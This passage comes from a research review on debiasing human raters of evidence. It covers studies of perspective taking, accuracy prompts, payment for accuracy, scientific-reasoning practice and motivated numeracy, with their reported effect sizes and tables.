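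One treatment was close to perspective taking. Participants read that circumstances shape people's political beliefs, gave their views on divisive issues, and then answered again as if they had been born into a different life. This reduced animosity towards the other party by 1.76 points on a 100-point scale. Another treatment told participants about the suffering behind an opponent's views. Republicans, for example, read about someone who opposed guns because a friend had been murdered by a person who bought one without a proper background check. This second treatment reduced animosity by 2.06 points.

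Both effects were statistically significant but well below the 5.0-point average across all 25 treatments. The most effective treatment, a video of people getting on well despite political disagreements, had an effect of 10.47 points. Seeing likeable opponents apparently reduces dislike more than working out why they think as they do.

The megastudy also measured what Voelkel and colleagues call biased evaluation of politicised facts, meaning scepticism about facts that favour the other party's worldview, such as the fact that its candidate lawfully won a recent presidential election. The control group averaged 51.6 out of 100 on this measure, and five of the 25 treatments significantly reduced it. Two treatments reduced denial of election results in particular. One stressed a shared national identity and the other showed what happens when democracies collapse, so neither involved taking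 an opponent's perspective.

Treatments that reduced animosity more also tended to reduce this scepticism more (the correlation between the two effects was 0.45). This supports the idea that disliking opponents makes people reject facts that favour those opponents. It also suggests that the two treatments closest to perspective taking had little effect on scepticism, since they had little effect on animosity. But the effects on animosity account for only about a fifth of the variation in the effects on scepticism, so they are a poor guide to how any single treatment affected scepticism. Sampling error in both sets of effects may have made the correlation look weaker than it is.

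Most of the 20 treatments that didn't produce a significant result probably had small effects or none, because the sample was large. If the treatment groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,000 people, and a treatment that lowered scepticism by two points had about an 85 percent chance of producing a significant result.

This measure still differs from a rating of a study. It covers only unwelcome facts, whereas the bias index also subtracts how people treat welcome ones, so someone who became more willing to believe anything would score as less biased on this measure. Accepting that a candidate won an election also requires no opinion about sample sizes or comparison groups.

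The effects on animosity also faded. When Voelkel and colleagues questioned some participants again about two weeks later, the estimated reductions were about a third of their original size. A rater who did such an exercise once, during training, would probably soon lose most of the benefit.

### Writing the opponent's case

People who have to produce arguments for a view they reject often become more open to it, which psychologists call self-persuasion. *Perspective Taking and Self-Persuasion* (Catapano, Tormala and Rucker, 2019) reports three preregistered experiments, with 2,734 participants in total, in which perspective taking weakened this effect. Participants who took the perspective of someone with the opposing view were less receptive to that view, and their attitudes changed less after they wrote arguments for it. This seems surprising, since imagining being an opponent should help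 people find better arguments for the opponent's view.

Catapano and colleagues attribute this to the values behind the arguments. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty, who cares most about protecting the innocent, has to argue against it. Without imagining an opponent's perspective, she might write that when a court executes the wrong man, the real murderer stays free, which appeals to something she already cares about. If she first imagines being a typical opponent, she might write that the state never has the right to take a life. She may think an opponent would say exactly this and still find it unconvincing, because she does not accept the principle behind it.

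If this explanation is right, the harm should shrink when the imagined opponent shares the writer's values. In line with this, a summary by the Institute for Public Relations reports that people who took the perspective of someone with similar values but a different attitude wrote arguments that fitted their own values, and found those arguments more acceptable. A supporter of the death penalty would therefore do better to imagine a retired police officer who has turned against executions than a campaigner who has always opposed them.

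Tuller and colleagues (2015) had earlier reported a more hopeful result, in which writing from an opponent's viewpoint moderated people's attitudes under certain conditions. This is compatible with the later experiments if the benefit depends on what people write. Writers might moderate their views when they come up with opposing reasons they can respect, but if those reasons seem alien to them, the exercise could reinforce their impression that the other side has nothing to offer.

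Both papers could also be correct if they used different comparison groups. Suppose that people who write nothing keep their attitudes, people who write opposing arguments in their own way move by 1 point, and people who write as an opponent move by 0.4 points. Perspective taking would then moderate attitudes compared with writing nothing, but reduce attitude change compared with ordinary argument writing. The practical advice would be to have people write the opposing arguments without the role play.

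How people see their relationship with the other side may also matter. *Putting Yourself in Their Shoes May Make You Less Open to Their Beliefs*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the wider evidence as mixed and notes that people may become more entrenched if they see the other view as competing with their own. In *Be Mindwise*, Nicholas Epley warns that asking people in a conflict to take the other side's perspective can push them further apart. By contrast, the people in Tetlock's 1989 experiment who moved towards their expected partner's views were preparing to talk with that partner and had some reason to want the conversation to go well.

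These findings concern attitudes to an issue, and it isn't obvious how much they carry over to ratings of a study. Arguments about method depend less on values than arguments about policy do. For example, a supporter of the death penalty could argue that "the second set of ten pairs answers the critics" as easily as an opponent could. Asking a rater to write an opponent's best defence of a study might therefore avoid the problem that Catapano and colleagues found, provided that she keeps to the method and doesn't discuss the morality of executions.

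Like reading counterarguments, successful self-persuasion could change a rater's mind about the conclusion without changing her standard for judging a method. She might then raise her rating of every study that finds no deterrence, including the bad ones.

### Predicting how an opponent would rate a study

The prediction task depends on people having some idea of what their opponents think. *Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) tested whether trying to adopt another person's perspective makes people more accurate about that person's mind. The researchers described several of their tests to 336 online workers, and about two-thirds of the answers predicted that it would. Across 25 experiments, people told to take the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate than those given no such instruction (*d* = −0.23, 95% CI [−0.32, −0.13]).

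Many of these experiments used tasks such as recognising emotions in photographs, which have little in common with rating a study. Three comparisons used a more similar task, in which participants predicted how strongly another person would agree with 21 statements, such as that police should use whatever force is necessary to maintain law and order. The perspective-taking instruction made no detectable difference to their accuracy. On a seven-point scale, predictions of a romantic partner's answers were off by an average of 1.52 points with the instruction and 1.56 without it in one experiment, and by 1.71 points either way in another. Predictions of a stranger's answers were off by an average of 1.98 points with the instruction and 1.97 without it.

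Eyal and colleagues explain why earlier research could seem more encouraging. People usually assume that others think much as they do, and perspective taking weakens that assumption. If researchers study only issues on which Republicans and Democrats are known to disagree, any shift in people's predictions away from their own opinions will make those predictions more accurate, even if they have learned nothing about the other side.

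The 2014 death-penalty ratings show how this could mislead. On a scale from −8 to 8, the average proponent rated the quality of the study that found deterrence at 4.02, and the average opponent rated it at −0.56. A proponent who gave the average rating and assumed opponents agreed with her would be wrong by 4.58 points. If an instruction made her shift her prediction by four points in the expected direction, her error would fall to 0.58.

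For the study that found no deterrence, the averages were 0.78 and 2.25. The same four-point shift would give a prediction of 4.78 and increase her error from 1.47 points to 2.53. She has learned to expect disagreement, but not how much to expect on each study. A researcher who tested only the first study would conclude that she now understood her opponents.

In their last experiment, Eyal and colleagues compared perspective taking with asking the other person directly. One member of each of 104 couples predicted the other's answers to 20 statements. Those in the perspective-taking group first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life. Others spent the five minutes asking their partner about all the statements, only the even-numbered ones, or only the odd-numbered ones.

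| Group | Average error | Exactly right, out of 20 | Thought they had exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used any strategy they liked | 1.46 | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Took partner's perspective | 1.71 | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asked about even-numbered statements | 1.15 | 7.43 | 14.45 |
| Asked about odd-numbered statements | 1.21 | 6.35 | 13.53 |
| Asked about all statements | 0.88 | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Perspective taking increased the average error (*d* = 0.68), while asking about every statement greatly reduced it (*d* = 1.85). These effect sizes are imprecise because each group had only about 20 couples, but the advantage of asking appeared on all three measures of accuracy. Participants also had little idea how well their method had worked. Those in every group greatly overestimated how many answers they had got right, and confidence didn't differ reliably between the groups.

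If people are this poor at predicting the opinions of someone they have lived with for years, a rater's guess about how an unknown opponent would judge a study deserves little trust. The guess may also be uncharitable in a contest. Eyal and colleagues cite competitive negotiations in which people who took an opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. A rater might similarly imagine an opponent who rejects every unwelcome study without considering it. She would then learn nothing about the study's method, and her own rating would look moderate by comparison.

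However, an inaccurate prediction could still be useful. Everyone in these experiments, including the control groups, had to predict what another person thought, so the comparison measured only the effect of the extra instruction. A rater, by contrast, normally has no reason to think about opponents. Eyal and colleagues suggest that perspective taking could help people use knowledge they already have but would otherwise overlook. A rater who asks herself what an opponent would say about a study's sample might remember a weakness she already knows about, even if real opponents would have objected to something else. Neither these experiments nor the megastudy tested that possibility with ratings of congenial and uncongenial studies.

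The couples' results suggest showing the rater what someone with different politics wrote about the same study, instead of asking her to imagine an opponent. She might need this for each study, because asking their partners about half the statements made people no more accurate about the other half. But those statements were chosen to be unrelated, and opponents' objections to one death-penalty study are probably a better guide to their objections to the next.

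Learning another person's real opinions also exposes people to social influence. After partners had discussed all 20 statements, their opinions correlated more strongly (0.44) than those of partners in the control group (0.31). If raters converged in the same way, the bias index would fall whether or not the opponent was right about the study. Giving raters a written objection, rather than only a score to move towards, at least lets them check the objection against the study's method.

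## Accuracy prompts and payment for accuracy

An accuracy prompt is a brief reminder that directs attention to whether content is true. It takes almost no effort, unlike imagining or reading an opponent's objections. Psychologists developed these prompts to reduce the sharing of false news on social media and have tested them on tens of thousands of people. Paying people for correct answers works differently, by giving them a stronger reason to be right.

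### The inattention account

Researchers still disagree about why people share false news. People may be unable to tell that it is false, or they may not care. According to the inattention account, most people do care and can often tell, but aren't thinking about truth when they decide what to share. They may be thinking about whether their friends will like the post or whether it suits their politics.

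Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, showed 853 Americans 15 true and 15 false headlines about the pandemic. They asked half of the participants whether each headline was accurate and the other half whether they would consider sharing it. Whether a headline was true had a fairly large effect on accuracy judgments (*d* = 0.66) and a very small one on willingness to share (*d* = 0.12). About a third more people were willing to share the false headlines than thought them accurate.

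This gap fits the inattention account, but it would also appear if people knowingly shared falsehoods, for example to provoke others. *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy* explains how a prompt can distinguish between the two explanations. A reminder about accuracy tells people nothing new if they know a headline is false and want to share it anyway, but it may change the minds of those who haven't thought about whether it is true.

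### The average effect on sharing

In the most common prompt, participants rate the accuracy of one headline unrelated to the topic, and are sometimes falsely told it is a pretest for another study. They then say how likely they would be to share a series of true and false headlines. In other prompts, participants say how important they think it is to share only accurate news, are told that most people think it very important, watch a 30-second video, or read a few tips on spotting false news. None of these prompts shows which of the later headlines are true.

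Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach*, combined all 20 eligible experiments that their group ran in the United States between 2017 and 2020, with 26,863 participants. The table shows average willingness to share headlines on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharing discernment is willingness to share true headlines minus willingness to share false ones.

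| | True headlines | False headlines | Sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 0.396 | 0.341 | 0.055 |
| Accuracy prompt | 0.404 | 0.309 | 0.095 |

In the formal estimate, which weights the experiments differently, prompts raised discernment by 0.038, or about a fifth of a point on the original six-point scale. Almost all of this increase came from false headlines, which people became 10 percent less willing to share. The paper also describes the result as a 72 percent increase in discernment, but that percentage is large only because discernment was so low to begin with.

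Eleven of the 20 experiments had not been published, so journals' preference for positive results can't explain the average. Pennycook and Rand also analysed every experiment the same way, although they had preregistered only five. The main weakness is that one group ran all 20. Effects on discernment also varied between experiments more than chance would explain, and they were larger among workers on Mechanical Turk than in samples closer to the general population.

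### An independent replication

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, had already repeated the second experiment from the 2020 paper, in which rating one unrelated headline nearly tripled discernment about COVID-19 news. They used the original procedure but replaced some outdated headlines with help from the original researchers. They planned to recruit more people only if the first round did not replicate the original result. Among the 701 participants in that round, the prompt had no detectable effect on discernment (*p* = 0.67).

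After a second round of data collection brought the total to 1,583 participants, discernment in the replication was significantly higher with the prompt. The difference between true and false headlines had a *d* of 0.10 without the prompt and 0.14 with it. In the original experiment, the values were 0.05 and 0.14, so the benefit in the replication was about half as large. On the scale from 0 to 1, the prompt raised discernment in the replication by 0.015 (95% CI [0.003, 0.027]), compared with 0.034 for the same type of prompt in the later meta-analysis.

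Roozenbeek and colleagues tested the data twice without correcting for it, which raises the risk of a false positive. A common correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.03. The main result (*p* = 0.017) would still be significant, but a simpler comparison of participants' average scores (*p* = 0.044) would not. There is therefore some evidence of an effect, but it is weak. The entry *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* in FORRT's catalogue of replications lists this replication and one other, and records the outcome of both as mixed.

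The effect may also wear off quickly. Other kinds of reminder in psychology can fade within seconds, and an exploratory analysis in the replication found some evidence that the prompt worked mostly on the first few headlines. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A 'Nudge' May Not Be Enough to Counter Fake News Online*, Roozenbeek called the effect "small and fleeting".

The meta-analysis includes eight experiments, with 10,236 participants, that recorded the order of the headlines. In these experiments, the accuracy prompt raised discernment by 0.065 on the first four headlines and by 0.045 on the rest. The effect therefore weakened early and then held steady for the remainder of a session of 20 to 30 headlines. Raters work through far more items than that, so the prompt could still wear off for them.

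In *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment*, Calianos, Seo and colleagues (2024) at Dartmouth College tested the same accuracy prompt together with an attempt to reduce hostility between parties. Participants first played a game for money with what they believed was a supporter of the other party, who gave them either a generous amount or nothing. Generous treatment made them less hostile to the other party but had almost no effect on discernment. This is a reason to doubt that making raters like their opponents more would improve how they handle information, even though hostility and biased judgment tend to go together.

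The prompt did slightly better. Among 785 people who said they shared political news, it raised discernment by 0.14 on a six-point scale, or 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers had planned to use a broader sample that included people who never share political news, and they found no effect in that sample.

### The dispute about Republicans

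If people share false news through inattention, accuracy prompts should help supporters of both parties, but if they share it because it helps their side, prompts should do least for those with the strongest partisan motive. Researchers who favour the partisan explanation suspected that prompts worked poorly for Republicans, who tend to share more false news in American studies.

In the 2021 replication, the accuracy prompt had a significant effect on Democrats but not on Republicans, though the difference between the two effects was not itself significant. In 2022 a group led by Sander van der Linden, one of the replication's authors, argued in a letter to *Psychological Science* that prompts had little to no effect on Republicans. Gordon Pennycook thought that, if true, this would make prompts hardly worth introducing on a large scale, because so much of the research on false news in the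 United States concerns right-wing content.

The two camps then analysed the same data together, in what is called an adversarial collaboration. *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines* (2024), whose lead author was Cameron Martel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, covers 21 experiments with 27,828 participants. The teams ran 70 versions of the analysis, varying how they measured participants' politics, whom they excluded and which prompts they counted.

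Accuracy prompts improved discernment among Republicans and conservatives in all 70 analyses, which settled the original question of whether prompts work for Republicans. Fleischman (2024) reports in *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides* that prompts reduced Republicans' sharing of false headlines by 3.3 to 14.6 percent, depending on the analysis, and Democrats' by 7.6 to 19.1 percent.

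The camps did not agree on whether prompts work less well for Republicans than for Democrats. In half of the analyses, the effect was significantly smaller for Republicans. It was smaller when the prompt consisted of rating a single headline, which van der Linden's side had named in advance as the most important case. But the difference varied with the measure of politics, the exclusion rules and the type of prompt. Pennycook told Fleischman that it was "pretty ambiguous" whether the effect was really smaller, and that any difference would be hard to detect.

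These results give some support to both sides. Because the 70 analyses use the same people, they are not independent tests. A figure of 50 percent therefore means that the answer depends on reasonable choices about method, not that there is an even chance of a real difference. A modest difference between the parties would also be compatible with both explanations, since partisan motives could limit a prompt's effect without eliminating it.

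### Why prompts may do little for raters

These experiments measured what people were willing to share. Asking people to rate the quality of evidence already directs their attention to quality, so accuracy prompts may have little inattention to correct.

The most relevant evidence comes from *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions* (Bell and Buchner, 2024). Earlier researchers had asked about accuracy with the words "to the best of your knowledge" but about sharing with "would you consider", and the first wording could itself act as an accuracy prompt. Bell and Buchner used each wording with each question in three experiments, with 451, 595 and 610 participants in Germany and Britain.

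| How much better people told true from false with "to the best of your knowledge" (*d*) | Asked about sharing | Asked about accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, Germany | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Online panel, Germany | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Online panel, Britain | 0.48 | 0.13 |

The wording clearly affected decisions about sharing, but none of the differences for accuracy questions was significant. Bell and Buchner explain that people deciding what to share have several goals, such as being accurate and winning approval, whereas people answering a question about accuracy have only the goal of being accurate. If the three small differences were all in the same direction, their combined effect would be a *d* of about 0.14, which is just distinguishable from zero. The wording may therefore help people judge accuracy slightly, but far less than it helps them decide what to share.

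When researchers presented accuracy to conservatives as part of their identity, participants said they valued accuracy more, but which headlines they believed did not change significantly.

The inattention account suggests that an accuracy prompt might help a rater who chooses the better of two complete answers, although none of the experiments above tested this. She has to weigh tone, length, clarity and the quality of the sources. Her task is therefore more like deciding what to share, and she could easily choose the more pleasant answer without thinking about its evidence. A rater who has to score the quality of a source directly has less to gain from a prompt.

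Prompts also rely on what people already believe. Across 15 of the group's experiments, they reduced sharing most for the headlines other people had judged least plausible, with a correlation of 0.77 between the effect and perceived accuracy. That is good evidence for the mechanism, but it means prompts lead people to act on their own sense of what is true. Similarly, in the 16-country study described in *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, prompts improved the quality of sharing in some countries, but not in those where people were more likely to believe misinformation.

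A death penalty supporter who is about to rate an unwelcome study −3 already believes the study is weak. Reminding her to think about accuracy might only make her more confident in the low score.

A prompt can improve discernment without reducing bias. Suppose people's willingness to share congenial headlines is 0.50 if they are true and 0.45 if they are false, and for uncongenial headlines it is 0.40 and 0.35. A prompt that lowers willingness to share both kinds of false headline by 0.04 raises discernment, the gap between true and false headlines, from 0.05 to 0.09. The preference for congenial headlines stays at 0.10.

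In Pennycook and Rand's experiments with political headlines, people without a prompt were more willing to share congenial headlines than uncongenial ones by 0.10, about twice the difference between true and false headlines. Prompts raised discernment, the gap between sharing true and false headlines, by 0.015 more for congenial headlines than for uncongenial ones. If all of that extra improvement came from people sharing fewer congenial falsehoods, and half the headlines were false, the preference for congenial headlines would fall by less than 0.01. This rough estimate from averages suggests that prompts removed less than a tenth of the partisan bias in sharing.

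### Paying people to be right

Payment can improve judgments even when people are already thinking about accuracy. According to the American Psychological Association's statement, payment made people better at telling true headlines from false ones and reduced their partisan bias. This result comes from four experiments with 3,364 Americans. Participants saw 16 political headlines, half of them true and half congenial to each party, and answered to the best of their knowledge whether each was accurate. Some could earn a dollar for getting at least 15 right, or 50 cents for at least 13.

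The first experiment had 462 participants. Payment raised the average number of correct answers from 10.4 to 11.0. The measure of bias was the number of congenial headlines a person called true minus the number of uncongenial ones, and it fell 31 percent, from 1.91 to 1.31. This measure is close to the bias index. The experiment also measured what people judged to be true, not what they would share, so its results are more informative about raters than those of the experiments on prompts.

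Payment mainly increased belief in true but uncongenial headlines. In that experiment, it raised the share of them that people accepted from 38 to 52 percent. Across all four experiments, its effect on such headlines was nearly medium-sized (*d* = 0.47), but it did not significantly reduce belief in false headlines, whether congenial or uncongenial. Celniker found that people who know a study's result distort their ratings mainly by marking down unwelcome studies, so payment may address the larger part of this bias. But it might not stop a rater from accepting a weak study whose result she likes.

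A second experiment, with 998 people, shows that a different reward can undo the benefit of paying for accuracy. Some participants could earn money by predicting how much members of their own party would like each headline, and others could earn it both for that and for judging accuracy.

| Payment for | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 |
| Accuracy | 11.0 |
| Predicting their party's reaction | 9.8 |
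| Both | 10.4 |

People paid for both accuracy and predictions did significantly worse than those paid only for accuracy, and not significantly better than those paid for neither. Making the predictions may have been enough to get them thinking about politics, so the payment for predictions may not have caused the worse results. Still, a developer that rewards raters for agreeing with colleagues of similar politics could be encouraging them to think much as these participants did.

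The fourth experiment also tested a cheaper alternative to payment. Participants read that most people value accuracy and that sharing false content harms one's reputation, and learned that they would receive feedback on their answers at the end. This raised acceptance of true but uncongenial headlines from 35 to 44 percent, compared with 49 percent for payment. Its effects on overall accuracy and on bias were less than half those of payment, and neither was significant. The message combined several elements, including something close to accountability, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

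Payment also seemed to help conservatives at least as much as liberals, whereas van der Linden's side found that single-headline prompts helped conservatives less. The payment result would make sense if partisans differ partly in how much they want to be right. But the researchers advised caution about this comparison, even though the combined analysis included more than 2,000 people.

### Changed beliefs or changed answers

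People who answer differently for money may not have changed their beliefs. A Republican who knows that unemployment fell under a Democratic president might say that it rose, to show support for her party. Paying her for the correct answer removes that temptation and leaves her belief as it was.

Political scientists have used payment to test whether people give survey answers that favour their party but that they don't believe. John Bullock and colleagues (2015) found that small payments for correct answers sharply narrowed the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers to factual questions about politics. They also paid some people for saying they didn't know, which gave them a reason not to guess in their party's favour. Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna (2015) found that payment reduced partisan differences in answers about the economy. Both teams concluded that surveys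 exaggerate how far partisans disagree about facts.

In the experiments with headlines, payment may have stopped people from cheering, made them think harder, or led them to guess what fact-checkers would say. Paid participants spent slightly longer on each headline (*d* = 0.16), which suggests some extra thought. Few said that they had given answers they didn't believe in order to earn the money, although people may not admit to that. The unpaid message also had some effect, and it gave participants no financial reason to guess what fact-checkers would say. These results don't show how much each of the three processes contributed.

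A developer may not need to know whether payment changes raters' beliefs or only their ratings. If a rater privately thinks an unwelcome study is sound but marks it down to make a point, paying her to be accurate corrects the rating without changing her mind.

Khanna and Sood (2018) gave people tables of figures like those Guay and Johnston used, and paid some of them for correctly reporting what the figures showed. Payment removed part of the bias, which means that some unpaid participants had understood an unwelcome result but given the congenial answer anyway. But paying people to report unwelcome results correctly also made them more biased in judging how credible those results were. They apparently acknowledged what the table showed and then found a reason to distrust it.

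If a developer paid raters for correctly judging whether a passage supports a claim, their bias could shift to judgments that don't affect their pay. For example, a study might report more murders in the death-penalty state in eight of ten pairs of states. A rater who loses money by denying this will probably admit it, but she can still express her dislike of the result by giving the study a lower score for quality. Paying her to match experts' quality scores would also reward her for copying any bias the experts share.

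## Method checks, bias warnings and clearer presentation

Accuracy prompts and payments are meant to make people care more about being right. Other interventions instead change how people examine evidence or how it is presented. One of the simplest is to have people practise judging research before they judge the study in question.

### Practising scientific reasoning

Drummond and Fischhoff (2019), in *Does “putting on your thinking cap” reduce myside bias*, tested this in three experiments with 605, 870 and 824 Americans. Participants either supported or opposed the Affordable Care Act, the health insurance law known as Obamacare. They read a news-style article about a study of the law's effect on young adults' access to care. The study's method was the same in both versions of the article, but in one the law had improved access and in the other it had not. Participants then rated the study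 on six statements, such as whether it was convincing and carefully conducted, and the researchers averaged the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

Some participants practised on 11 short scientific reasoning problems before rating the study. The control group solved them afterwards. In the second experiment, another group practised arithmetic instead. In the third, the researchers told one group that the problems would warm up its scientific thinking skills, then asked it to use those skills to judge the quality of the science in the article.

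The table shows how much higher people rated the study when its result was congenial. Each person rated only one version, so this gap measures bias in place of the bias index.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 0.18 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
| Practised scientific reasoning | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Practised arithmetic | – | 0.50 | – |
| Practised scientific reasoning and told to apply it | – | – | 0.39 |

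Only the last group was significantly less biased than its control group (*p* = 0.03). The gap between its ratings of the congenial and uncongenial studies was about half the control group's, because it rated the congenial study 0.28 points lower and the uncongenial study 0.16 points higher. In the first experiment, practice had made people more critical of both versions but had not reduced their bias.

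Drummond and Fischhoff conclude that people need a clear signal to use the skills they have. That would explain why this instruction, which gave people something to do, worked when a bare request to be unbiased had done little in 1984. But the third experiment is weak evidence that the instruction mattered. Practice alone removed 0.34 points of bias there, and the instruction removed only another 0.10, a difference with a standard error of about 0.2. The first two experiments are better evidence, because practice alone did not reduce bias in them. No group received the instruction without the practice, so the instruction might also have worked by itself.

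The last two experiments included a more specific check on the method, in which participants chose the best of three criticisms of the study. The right answer was that the young adults affected by the law, aged 19 to 25, might differ in other ways from the comparison group, aged 26 to 34. Practice raised the share who chose it from 73 to 81 percent in the second experiment and from 69 to 77 percent in the third. People were about equally likely to choose it whether or not they liked the study's result.

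So people recognised the flaw even-handedly but still rated the study in a biased way. The bias may have affected how much they held the flaw against the study more than whether they noticed it. But choosing a flaw from a list is easier than finding one unprompted, and people may still search harder for flaws in unwelcome studies when they have no list.

Many participants also seem to have read carelessly. Only 59 percent in the second experiment and 54 percent in the third could identify the study's finding from four options. Someone who misread the result can't have favoured it because they liked it, so more attentive readers might have shown a larger bias.

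### Warnings and reminders to be critical

Another option is to tell people about the bias. In 1982 Baruch Fischhoff divided debiasing methods into warning people, describing the bias to them, giving them feedback on their performance, and changing how they approach the task. He reviewed research on hindsight bias and overconfidence and found that warnings and descriptions had little effect. Milkman, Chugh and Bazerman (2009) reached the same conclusion in a later review. Feedback and changes in how people approached the task looked more promising.

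Like a request for fairness, a warning about bias can fail because raters accept it but think it applies to other people. However, in the firefighter experiment, learning about the bias was about as effective at correcting opinions as writing counterarguments.

In *Misplaced trust*, O'Brien, Palmer and Albarracín (2021) ran four experiments with false claims about an invented virus and about genetically modified food. People who trusted science were more likely to believe the claims when the claims came with scientific references. A general reminder of the value of critical evaluation reduced belief in the false claims, while a reminder of the value of trusting science did not.

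A citation in an AI answer can make a claim look better supported than it is. A test that uses only false claims can't show whether a debiasing intervention made people more discerning or just more suspicious.

### A table in which the larger number misleads

Judging evidence often starts with working out what some figures show. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) designed a problem in which a quick look gives the wrong answer. Participants read about an invented study of cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns, and saw the four counts below but not the last two columns. Guay and Johnston later used the same numbers.

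| | Crime decreased | Crime increased | Total | Share with a decrease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities with a ban | 223 | 75 | 298 | 74.8% |
| Cities without a ban | 107 | 21 | 128 | 83.6% |

The question is whether crime was more likely to fall in cities with a ban or in cities without one. Many people look only at the top row, where 223 is much larger than 75, and conclude that bans reduce crime. But crime also fell in most of the cities without a ban. Others look only at the first column and see that 223 is larger than 107, but there were more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one.

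The proportions in the last column give the answer. Crime fell in a smaller share of the cities with a ban, so those cities were more likely to see an increase. Swapping the two column headings reverses the correct answer without changing the numbers, so the researchers could give some people a welcome result and others an unwelcome one. A neutral version used the same counts to show whether a skin cream had cured a rash.

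A supporter of gun control who sees 223 beside 75 gets the answer she hoped for and has little reason to continue. An opponent of gun control has a reason to look again, and may notice the other row and work out the percentages. According to the theory of motivated numeracy, people who are good with numbers use this skill mostly when their first impression is unwelcome. They should therefore be *more* biased than people who can't do the calculation.

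### Whether better reasoners are more biased

Kahan and colleagues tested 1,111 American adults, 59 percent of whom chose the wrong answer. In the skin-cream version, more numerate people did better regardless of their politics. In the gun version, the researchers estimated that partisans who had answered seven of nine numeracy questions correctly were 45 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly if the right answer suited their politics. For those who had answered three correctly, the difference was 25 points.

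If the theory were right, a developer could make the problem worse by hiring raters who are better with numbers. But the estimated difference between the two groups was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true difference could have been very small.

*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021) repeated the test. Gustafsson and colleagues, whose experiments appear below, count it among the studies in which people did better with congenial results. Its findings on the more surprising claim about numeracy were mixed, according to Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They list one independent team in Australia that replicated the claim, six teams that failed to, and two others with mixed results.

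Stagnaro and colleagues then ran a larger test with 2,355 people from a nationally representative American panel, which one of the original researchers had confirmed was representative enough. They used the original numbers with five political topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the result suited their politics. Numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the result was welcome. For gun control, the original topic, the bias appeared mainly among people with below-average numeracy. This was the opposite of the prediction, but the difference was not significant.

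They also examined whether people were relying on their politics or on what they already believed about the policy. Controlling for prior beliefs reduced the effect of politics only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, and prior beliefs had a separate effect of 6.1 points. This is some of the better evidence that the bias is more than a sensible use of existing beliefs, although a single question about a policy may not capture all of a person's beliefs about it.

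Research on ratings is less settled. In the Affordable Care Act experiments, people who scored higher on scientific reasoning were no more biased in the first experiment, slightly more biased in the second and significantly more biased in the third. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* found that more numerate people judged two opposing studies more evenly, but could not determine whether numeracy weakened the effect of their attitudes. People who reason better probably make fewer mistakes with figures, but there is little reason to expect them to judge evidence more fairly.

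### Research before the problem

In *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020) tried to make people think more actively before they saw the table. They recruited 746 participants, mostly British, and changed the political topic to whether a stricter immigration policy reduced radicalisation. Participants first spent about ten minutes researching the general topic, using either any online sources they liked or rbutr, a website that links articles to rebuttals.

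Neither method worked better than the other. Only 43 percent of participants read the table correctly, about the same as in the original experiment, and their political outlook still affected which results they got right. More numerate participants were not detectably more biased, but the sample was less than half the planned size.

The experiment can't show whether the research helped, because every participant did it. Some participants also had trouble getting rbutr to work. Still, the similar error rate makes a large benefit unlikely, plausibly because reading about immigration policy doesn't teach people to compare 223 out of 298 with 107 out of 128. Similarly, practising scientific reasoning may not help people who don't apply it to the study in front of them.

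### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Kahan argues that when people like a result, they interpret it more accurately because they work harder until they find the correct calculation. McKenna and Dunning (2024) asked people for their reasons in *Psychological mechanisms underlying the biased interpretation of numerical scientific evidence*, in which 2,799 participants across three studies interpreted figures about gun control. In the first two studies, participants reached the right conclusion more often when they liked it but, contrary to Kahan's account, they were no more likely to have found a valid statistical reason for it.

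The table above shows how this can happen. An opponent of gun control could point out that crime increased in 75 cities with a ban and only 21 without one, and conclude that bans make an increase more likely. Her answer is right, but she reached it by finding a pair of numbers that supports her view. Comparing them is as faulty as comparing 223 with 107, since both comparisons ignore how many cities were in each group.

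McKenna and Dunning call this "expressive rationalization". It explains why numeracy need not be related to the bias, since anyone can find a convenient pair of numbers. The reasons people gave, valid or not, had some influence on how they judged further scenarios, so McKenna and Dunning also argue that people weren't simply stating their preferred conclusion whatever the data. Statistical training did not reduce the bias.

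The result means that an employer of raters can't treat a correct answer as proof that the rater checked the evidence correctly. She may have approved an accurate claim about a table because she welcomed it, and would have rejected an equally accurate claim that was unwelcome.

### Explaining the calculation or displaying the result

If people settle for whichever comparison suits them, making the right one easier to find might help. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested two ways of doing this. They gave British participants invented figures on whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns with more generous rules for Muslim prayer rooms. Each participant answered once without help and once with it.

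In the first experiment, with 974 people, the help was a text that explained the calculation step by step and gave the resulting percentages. For example, support had risen in 181 of 242 towns with more generous rules (75 percent) and in 87 of 104 with unchanged rules (84 percent). In the second experiment, with 1,004 people, the researchers put the percentages in the table beside the counts.

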